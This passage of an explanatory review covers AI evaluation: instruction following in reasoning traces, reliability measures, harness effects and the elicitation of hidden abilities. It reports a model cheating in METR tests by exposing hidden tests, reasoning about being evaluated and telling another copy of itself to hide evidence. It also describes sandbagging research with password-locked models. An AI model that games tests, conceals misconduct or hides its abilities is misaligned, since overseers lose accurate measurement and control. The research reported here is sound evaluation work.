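| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

Choosing which failures to replay also mattered. When the researchers picked them at random, the Llama model scored 79.9 per cent on IFEval, barely more than with partial credit. The method needs instructions that divide neatly into separate requirements, because it removes the unmet ones. That would be hard to do with a request for a funnier speech.

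### Instruction tuning and preference training

Developers were already tying language-model outputs to requests on a large scale before these methods appeared. A base model trained only to continue text might respond to "Write a poem about rain" with more writing exercises, because such sentences often appear in lists. It may be able to write the poem, but the request does not yet make it do so.

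Instruction tuning fine-tunes the model on requests paired with good responses. Each example makes its response more likely after that request, so the model learns to respond differently to different requests. In preference training, people compare responses to the same request, and the developer trains a second model to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then uses these predictions as rewards. As in goal-conditioned learning, the reward depends on how well the response fits the request, so an apology can score well after a complaint and badly after a request for a recipe.

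OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) reports that InstructGPT showed tuned models following users' intentions much better than base models, even when the tuned models were substantially smaller. The training examples cover enough kinds of request that models can often follow new ones, much as a goal-conditioned arm can push a box to a new spot.

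But this training can only tie requests to the outputs it scores. In RLVR, the reasoning trace affects the reward only through the final answer. If a user asks a model to reason in capital letters, and the model answers correctly without doing so, it gets the same reward as if it had complied. RLVR therefore doesn't reward the model for following instructions about the form of its reasoning. A model could write in capitals whenever a user wants a capitalised answer, and still fail to do so in its trace.

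### Instructions about the reasoning trace

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning traces. It paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with six types of instruction: reason in a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capitals, or avoid commas. The six models tested had between 14 billion and 671 billion parameters. All were open models, because the companies behind closed models did not make full traces available.

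The same instruction applied to the trace in one condition and, in the other, to reasoning that the model had to write out in its main response. On average, the models complied in 57.3 per cent of main responses but only 15.6 per cent of traces. Qwen3-235B, which complied most often in main responses, did so in 78.7 per cent of them and in 25.0 per cent of its traces. Telling three of the models exactly which part of the output counted as reasoning hardly changed compliance.

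Compliance varied widely between instructions. No model produced a reasoning trace entirely in capitals or in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75 per cent of its main responses. Models followed language instructions more often. DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them, and every other model followed at least 27 per cent. However, 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would also score 27 per cent.

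The result for word limits is also hard to interpret. The researchers set each limit so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would meet it without instruction. That model usually wrote the shortest traces of the six models, so the other five would probably meet the limits less often by chance.

When a trace broke the rule, the researchers told the model so and asked it to answer again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points but stayed below 45 per cent for every model. Much of the gain came from word limits, partly because the models tended to reason more briefly the second time.

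The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which the trace followed the instruction. They made these examples by editing the model's own traces, using simple rules for instructions about capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, and another language model for the rest.

| Training examples | Traces that complied | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
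| 953 | 44% | 68% |

After training on 238 examples, compliance rose from 0 to 35 per cent for the instruction to use capitals, from 0 to 14 per cent for disclaimers and from 0 to 9 per cent for JSON. Compliance with word limits fell at first but exceeded its original level after the longer training. The model's inability to follow these instructions in its trace was therefore not permanent, and a small amount of fine-tuning may have drawn out an ability it already had. Accuracy also fell, which Kwon and colleagues attribute mainly to overfitting on training questions unlike those in the test.

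### Reasoning and instructions about the answer

If training strengthens only what it rewards, practice at mathematics might weaken a model's response to other instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a test for this, MathIF, in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It has 420 mathematics problems, each with one, two or three added requirements, such as answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements in 50.7 per cent of its responses.

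Fu and colleagues also trained four base models with fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, with reinforcement learning, or with both. The clearest decline was in Qwen2.5-7B, which met all the requirements on 67 of the 420 problems before training, 44 after reinforcement learning alone, 33 after fine-tuning alone and 32 after both. Its average mathematics score rose from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. The other three models started lower and changed much less. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 42 problems to 40 with reinforcement learning alone, which could easily be chance.

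Adding a small reward for putting markers around the reasoning brought the 7-billion-parameter model back up to 61 problems. That reward was unrelated to the added requirements, so the decline may partly reflect a general loss of attention to format.

Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions even without any new training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' direct answers with their answers when asked to reason step by step first. On the 541 prompts of IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with reasoning. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. All the models also did worse on ComplexBench, a test with instructions that depend on one another, though some of the drops were very small.

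Li and colleagues read the responses to find out why. Reasoning often helped with formats and unusual wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content carefully but missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. The weights were the same with and without reasoning, so a change in training cannot explain these declines.

Reasoning can also improve compliance. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, of the AI company Yellow.ai, tested models on 600 customer-support queries with detailed instructions about tone, format and subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 instructions with its reasoning mode off and 1,094 with it on, 9 per cent fewer. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, broke the fewest, at 660. The language model Claude 4 Sonnet judged the violations and was also one of the models tested, so its own good result deserves some caution. Planning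 may help a model follow long customer-support instructions but not a ban on commas.

### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between traces and answers fits the idea that training never tied traces to instructions, but it does not prove it. A difference in length could produce a similar gap, because one slip is enough to break a rule about capitals or commas. If a model complied in 99 per cent of its sentences, in both traces and answers, 82 per cent of 20-sentence answers would comply in full, but only 13 per cent of 200-sentence traces would.

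Fu and colleagues also found that longer traces went with lower compliance in the three models they examined. When they repeated the requirements at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent. The original instruction may have been too far back in the text to have much influence.

But length cannot easily explain why no trace was entirely in capitals, even on easy questions that need little reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points lower in its traces than in its main responses on school word problems, but only 26.2 points lower on AIME problems. If length were the main cause, the gap should have been larger on the harder problems, which usually need more reasoning.

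Difficulty has some effect too. Kwon and colleagues found that models followed instructions about their traces more often on question sets they answered more accurately. The correlation averaged 0.78 across models and stayed positive for each one after adjustment for trace length. However, each correlation rests on only five question sets, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.39 to 0.10 after the adjustment. The questions were the same in both conditions, so difficulty alone cannot explain why models followed instructions less often in their traces than in their answers.

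The instruction may also interfere with the reasoning, since models learn to reason mostly from ordinary prose and might do it less well in JSON or in capitals. Training for correct answers would then discourage compliance in the trace, not just fail to encourage it. By the time the model writes the main response, it has usually solved the problem and only has to write out the solution again, so an awkward format does little harm there. The fine-tuned model's lower accuracy is as consistent with this explanation as with overfitting.

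The fine-tuning experiment does not show what caused the original failure, because examples of compliance would probably raise compliance whatever the cause. A better test would reward two copies of a model equally for correct answers, but reward only one for following instructions about its trace. If that copy also followed new types of instruction, with traces as long as before and no loss of accuracy, missing training would explain the failure much more convincingly than length or conflict.

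## Measuring what a model can do reliably

An average score can hide the difference between reliable and occasional success, so an evaluator has to repeat each task and report more than the average.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises as k grows. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. At p = 0.9, an agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it succeeds in all eight only 43 per cent of the time. It would need p = 0.994 to succeed in all eight 95 per cent of the time.

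When c of n attempts at a task succeed, the usual estimate of the chance that all k succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate for k = 5 is 0.5. Raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, but that shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky sample pushes the result up more than an equally unlucky one pulls it down.

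In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of a shop or airline, such as a request to return a water bottle, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61 per cent of its attempts at the retail tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on about 25 per cent of those tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2 per cent, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

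Two models can differ much more in reliability than in average success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times from the same starting state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts, and in all 20 on 47.5 per cent of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 per cent of attempts, but in all 20 on only 17.6 per cent of tasks. The two models were therefore 9 points apart in average success but 30 points apart in the share of tasks that a business could hand over with some confidence. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4 per cent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 per cent every time, so it was inconsistent on almost four-fifths of the tasks.

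Some of this variation comes from outside the agent. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and its answers may be clearer in one attempt than in the next. Real customers vary too, but a developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know whether the agent or the simulated customer caused a failure.

An agent that succeeds in all 20 attempts at a task may still fail in later ones. An agent with a 95 per cent success rate will pass five attempts in a row 77 per cent of the time and 20 in a row 36 per cent of the time. Twenty successes out of 20 show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is at least 86 per cent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls a task consistently solved if every run succeeds, a standard that is harder to meet with more runs.

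That study also compares versions of an agent task by task, using McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. If an update makes 12 tasks consistently solved and 4 others no longer consistently solved, the net gain of 8 could be due to chance. A split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

### Choosing a measure for users and safety evaluators

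A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of the eight works. Someone who lets an agent issue refunds needs every attempt to work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual estimates assume earlier attempts don't change the conditions for later ones. Outside a test, a failed refund may leave the account in a state the agent has never encountered.

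Safety evaluators need both measures, often for the same model. At least one success is the relevant standard for whether a model can find a way to break into a computer, since an attacker can usually try again. Every attempt matters when evaluators test whether the model reliably refuses to help, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 99 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts.

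Neither measure accounts for how bad a failure is. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Two agents that each fail once in a hundred attempts would get the same score, even if one fails by apologising and the other by deleting a customer's account. The review also lists robustness to changes in wording and tools separately from consistency. Running an identical request twenty times can't show how the agent will respond when a customer phrases it differently.

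### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a nonprofit research institute that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's performance on software tasks as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people doing it, and then has the model attempt the task several times. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

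A model's horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is 80 per cent rather than 50 per cent. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR has since published both figures for later models on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
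| Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Newer | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Newer | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

The choice of success rate can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50 per cent success rate but a shorter one at 80 per cent. These rankings are uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

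In METR's curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The two published values for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. With that slope, the model would fail about one in 28 tasks that take a person one minute, and its horizon at 99 per cent would be about seven seconds.

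METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, and the seven-second figure should not be taken literally. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring these horizons would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and broken tasks would affect the results much more. If one task in a hundred had a faulty checker, even a perfect model would score only 99 per cent.

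The published horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Failures on very easy tasks are extremely unlikely under a steep curve, so they make the fitted slope shallower. Removing them allows a steeper slope, which lowers the predicted success rates on long tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent.

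A horizon also combines tasks that the model always solves with tasks that it never solves. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that a 50 per cent success rate cannot distinguish a steady model from an erratic one. METR partly addresses this for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on the model for the tasks it always solved if they knew which ones those were, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

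### The effect of the harness

A test also measures the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares how many actions a model and people use, so it is not a simple success rate. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

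The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
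|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 per cent uses the best result from each harness. When both run at maximum effort, the difference is 36 points. Reasoning effort affects the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other.

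OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a larger difference.

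ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. A customer should look for results from the harness closest to the product they will use. An evaluator of dangerous abilities has more reason to use the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly build.

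Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort a trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the reports made a 55-point improvement look like 92 points.

A harness built for a particular family of models doesn't always help. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built around their models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's harness in 50.7 per cent of samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's harnesses evidently already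 gave the models most of what they needed for these tasks, whereas the ARC harness was deleting information that the model needed to play well.

Some failures with Claude Code looked more like bad habits than missing ability. In one task that limited the agent's queries to a function, Opus 4.5 several times used up most of its queries with a script that never printed the results. A different prompt might have avoided this, which is one reason *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the prompts, tools, memory and recovery rules along with every result.

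### Scoring rules and cheating

Scoring mistakes can make a model look less reliable or more reliable than it is. In METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex, the scoring program at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In τ-bench, an agent can earn full marks for returning the right item even if it broke the shop's rules by not asking the customer to confirm.

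In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

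| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed tasks by permitted means. This may underestimate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, which can be a poor measure of software engineering ability if the test is badly protected. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, and the upper limit of the estimate's interval rose to more than a year of continuous work.

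METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors. A better experiment would be to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks.

### Behaviours that do not appear in a test

Many safety tests look for a behaviour that should never happen, and it is easy to read too much into a test that finds none. If the behaviour has probability q in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on q, which is about 3/n for large n. After 100 trials without the behaviour, the bound is therefore about 3 per cent. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials, and a product with a million uses a day could still show the behaviour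 about 100 times a day.

The bound is the worst case the data allow, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But the calculation assumes that the evaluator would notice every occurrence. If a monitor detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator runs each of ten prompts 100 times and sees no bad behaviour, the 1,000 clean runs are good evidence about those ten prompts. But if some prompts reliably cause the behaviour and others never do, the runs amount to only ten independent trials, and up to 26 per cent of all prompts could still cause it. Repeating the same prompts would not reduce that figure.

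Test results may also be unrepresentative if a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a behaviour appears only when the model believes nobody is testing it, no number of trials without that behaviour can rule it out.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

An evaluator can sometimes learn about a behaviour before it appears, because a model assigns a probability even to text it doesn't produce. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model will respond to each test query with an unwanted behaviour. It then measures how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extrapolates that trend to far more queries than were tested.

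The extrapolation assumes, roughly, that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the largest probability towards zero by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. At that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst of a million about 0.065. An evaluator would almost certainly not see the behaviour in the first 1,000 responses, but it would occur about once in every 15 responses to the worst of the million queries.

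Jones and co-authors reported useful forecasts of behaviours such as giving information about dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method extracts more information from a small sample than counting occurrences does, but it still needs test queries that resemble real ones. If users later find a type of request missing from the sample, the trend may no longer hold.

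### Ability and tendency

A model's ability is what it can do when asked and helped to do well. Its tendency, or propensity, is what it does unasked. The two can differ widely. A model might write a working computer attack in 90 per cent of attempts when asked, but start one unasked in only one session in 100,000. With a million sessions a day, that would still mean about nine successful unrequested attacks daily. Another model might try much more often but nearly always fail.

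Tests of ability and tendency need different prompts. To measure ability, an evaluator tells the model clearly what to do and looks for the prompt and harness that produce its best performance. Tendency is measured by giving the model ordinary tasks in which a behaviour is possible but not requested, and counting how often it occurs. Searching for the prompt that produces the most misconduct would exaggerate the tendency in normal use, although it would show what a hostile user could get the model to do.

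The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why one test can't easily measure both a model's tendency to cheat and its ability to do a task honestly. Each cheating attempt was evidence of the tendency, but it hid whether the model could have succeeded without cheating. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a measured tendency applies to the particular setting tested.

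An overseer needs to know both a model's abilities and its tendencies. Abilities alone don't show how often the model will misuse them without being asked. An overseer who knows only the tendencies is also unprotected if a user requests the dangerous behaviour or a change in the prompt makes it more common. METR focused on ability in this evaluation because it considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but it expects tendencies to matter more as models improve.

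METR inferred that more serious tendencies would probably have come to light, because the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents that the company then shared. That inference is weaker for tendencies that include hiding, and in some of the incidents the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

For the same reason, METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misconduct. The model might have become better behaved, or training might have made it better at evading the monitors. METR argues that an evaluator cannot tell which is true from an ordinary pre-release test, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

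## Drawing out abilities that a model does not show

A model that solves only 5 per cent of a set of equations may be bad at algebra. It may also have had a prompt that left no room for working, or it may have learned in training to answer badly whenever it seems to be under test. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone. In elicitation, the evaluator changes the prompt, the tools or the weights to see how far the score rises.

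Underestimating a model's abilities matters most when they are dangerous, because a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards after a low score. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could arise. A model might sandbag strategically, a malicious developer might train it to, or a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide that knowledge.

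### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

The easiest method is to change the prompt. An evaluator can ask the model to write out its working, tell it to answer as an expert would, or include a few worked examples. This method assumes that the model will do its best once it understands the request, and that the evaluator can find wording that works. One failed prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

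A higher score after a new prompt can also be misleading. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models, so it mainly compared their scores under different prompts.

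Some of these prompts were unrelated to the tests, yet they often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the sandbaggers. The blue team had not expected them to help honest models. One sandbagger, Cedar, gained less from prompting than two honest models. The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly.

Tools and extra attempts can remove other obstacles. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes may succeed with a calculator, and better memory can greatly raise a score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise a success. But these methods depend on the model trying to succeed. A model that has learned in training to give wrong answers may keep giving them, even with a calculator and a thousand attempts.

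Fine-tuning can overcome that kind of reluctance, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how much tools would help. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance therefore has to combine the methods.

### Building models with a known hidden ability

To test an elicitation method, researchers need models with known hidden abilities, but they know of few natural examples. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

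For most tasks, the researchers took a model with 7 billion parameters and collected good answers and the answers of a weaker model. They fine-tuned the stronger model to give good answers when a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem, and weak answers otherwise. In 80 per cent of the weak examples they inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would not learn to give good answers whenever it saw an odd sentence.

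The password lets researchers measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers without using it:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10 per cent when locked, 60 per cent with the password and 50 per cent after elicitation, the method has recovered 80 per cent of the gap.

The experiments covered five tasks.

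| Task | Size | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 problems | Correct output on tests |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 problems | Correct answer |
| Explaining mistakes in programs | 3,726 problems | An explanation close in meaning to a reference |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 15,439 questions | Correct option |
| Applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits | 32 functions | Correct digits |

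The researchers used very small networks for the last task, which let them compare models locked by fine-tuning with models locked from the start of training. For the other four tasks, they used separate sets of problems for locking, elicitation and the final test.

### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning requires good answers, which the evaluator must get from a source such as a person or a stronger model. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single demonstration on tasks that required long answers, but they needed a few hundred on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. They suggest that a full response gives the model more information than a letter does and is harder to memorise. The correct option among four carries at most two bits of information, whereas a worked solution also shows the model how to work through a problem.

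The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it ended up better than Llama but worse than it was with the password, however many answers they used. This could be a serious problem for testing the strongest models. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was much better than the earlier model, the test could have understated its abilities.

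Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. On the task of explaining mistakes in programs, fine-tuning on the reference explanations left a large gap. The locked model had learned to imitate a strong model when given the password, and fine-tuning on samples from that strong model closed most of the gap.

Training the locked model on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked its abilities in others. After training on 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, such as algebra, the model did as well in the other areas as it did after training on a mixture. Unlocking also carried over between mathematics and programming when the same model was locked on both. Transfer between MMLU subjects was more variable. Unlocking usually spread even when each subject had its own password, although these locks were weaker to begin with. Such transfer is useful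 to an evaluator who can demonstrate ordinary chemistry but has no safe or expert demonstrations of dangerous chemistry.

Failure after fine-tuning is better evidence of a missing ability than failure after prompting, but only if the demonstrations were good, relevant and easy for the model to imitate. The lock may also have been unusually easy to remove. In the function task, networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks locked by fine-tuning. The researchers had also specifically trained their models to do well with the password, so an ability that was never trained to a high standard might be even harder to draw out.

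### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

When nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues had some of their best results with expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, without the password. The researchers then kept the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random, and fine-tuned the model on them.

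A simplified calculation shows why the starting success rate matters. Suppose the model gets 1 per cent of its answers right. About 6 of the 640 will be correct, so the 64 that go into training will include those 6 and about 58 wrong ones. If the next model is right as often as its training set was, its success rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent in one round, and another round brings it close to 100. But at a starting rate of one in 100,000, the chance of getting any correct answer in all 50 rounds is only 27 per cent.

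The experiments showed the same dependence. Without the password, the locked models imitated Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They succeeded often enough for expert iteration to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the better of two of its own answers, had similar results. Recovery was much worse in mathematics, which Pythia-1B is very bad at. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, reinforcement learning had no good behaviour to strengthen.

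Demonstrations at the start can fix this, as they did for Sudoku. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high performance in fewer steps when they fine-tuned the locked model on a few medium-quality answers before using reinforcement learning.

### What a failed training run rules out

A successful run gives a lower bound on the trained model's ability. If the model solves 60 per cent of new problems after training, a better method might still raise that figure. A failed run gives an upper bound only if a model with the ability would have produced some correct answers.

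Suppose an evaluator samples 64 attempts on each of 1,000 problems and none succeeds. The success rate is then probably very low for the prompts the evaluator used, but it could be higher with other prompts. A password-locked model could fail all 64,000 attempts, gain nothing from training, and still solve most of the problems when given the password.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can be made to explore too little during training, so tests that rely on reinforcement learning may understate what a model can do.

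An evaluator can check the method by hiding a known ability in a copy of the model and trying to recover it with the same prompts, rewards and number of attempts. If this fails, a lack of improvement in the original model is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If it works, that evidence is stronger, though an artificially hidden ability may be easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. Trying demonstrations before reinforcement learning also helps.

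### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and models with circuit-breaking, a stronger defence that disrupts the network's internal activity so that it can't answer coherently on protected subjects. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could draw out hidden abilities in these experiments. Activation steering, which changes the network's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights, could not. In programming, only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

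Le and colleagues revised the verdict on steering. They recorded a model's hidden state h when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and took the average difference as a direction v of length 1. Earlier steering had added a fixed amount along such a direction. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the position along it to the honest value t:

h → h − (hᵀv)v + tv.

In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, this position was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the position about 61 per cent of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, 29 per cent of the way, recovered only 26 per cent of the lost accuracy. A working method can therefore appear to fail if it moves the position too little.

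Grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99 and 94 per cent for two versions of Mistral-7B but 44 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on password-locked programming models that Le and colleagues built, but these locks may have been easier to bypass than those in *The Elicitation Game*. It failed on circuit-broken models, where later layers undid the change.

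The method needs examples of the model answering honestly, and an auditor who could get these with the password would have little need for grafting. However, two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, and a direction found on school science questions also drew out hidden answers on hazardous subjects. An auditor might therefore use honest answers on a harmless subject to investigate a dangerous one. This worked only when both abilities had been hidden in the same way, because prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different direction.

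### When fine-tuning recovers less than prompting

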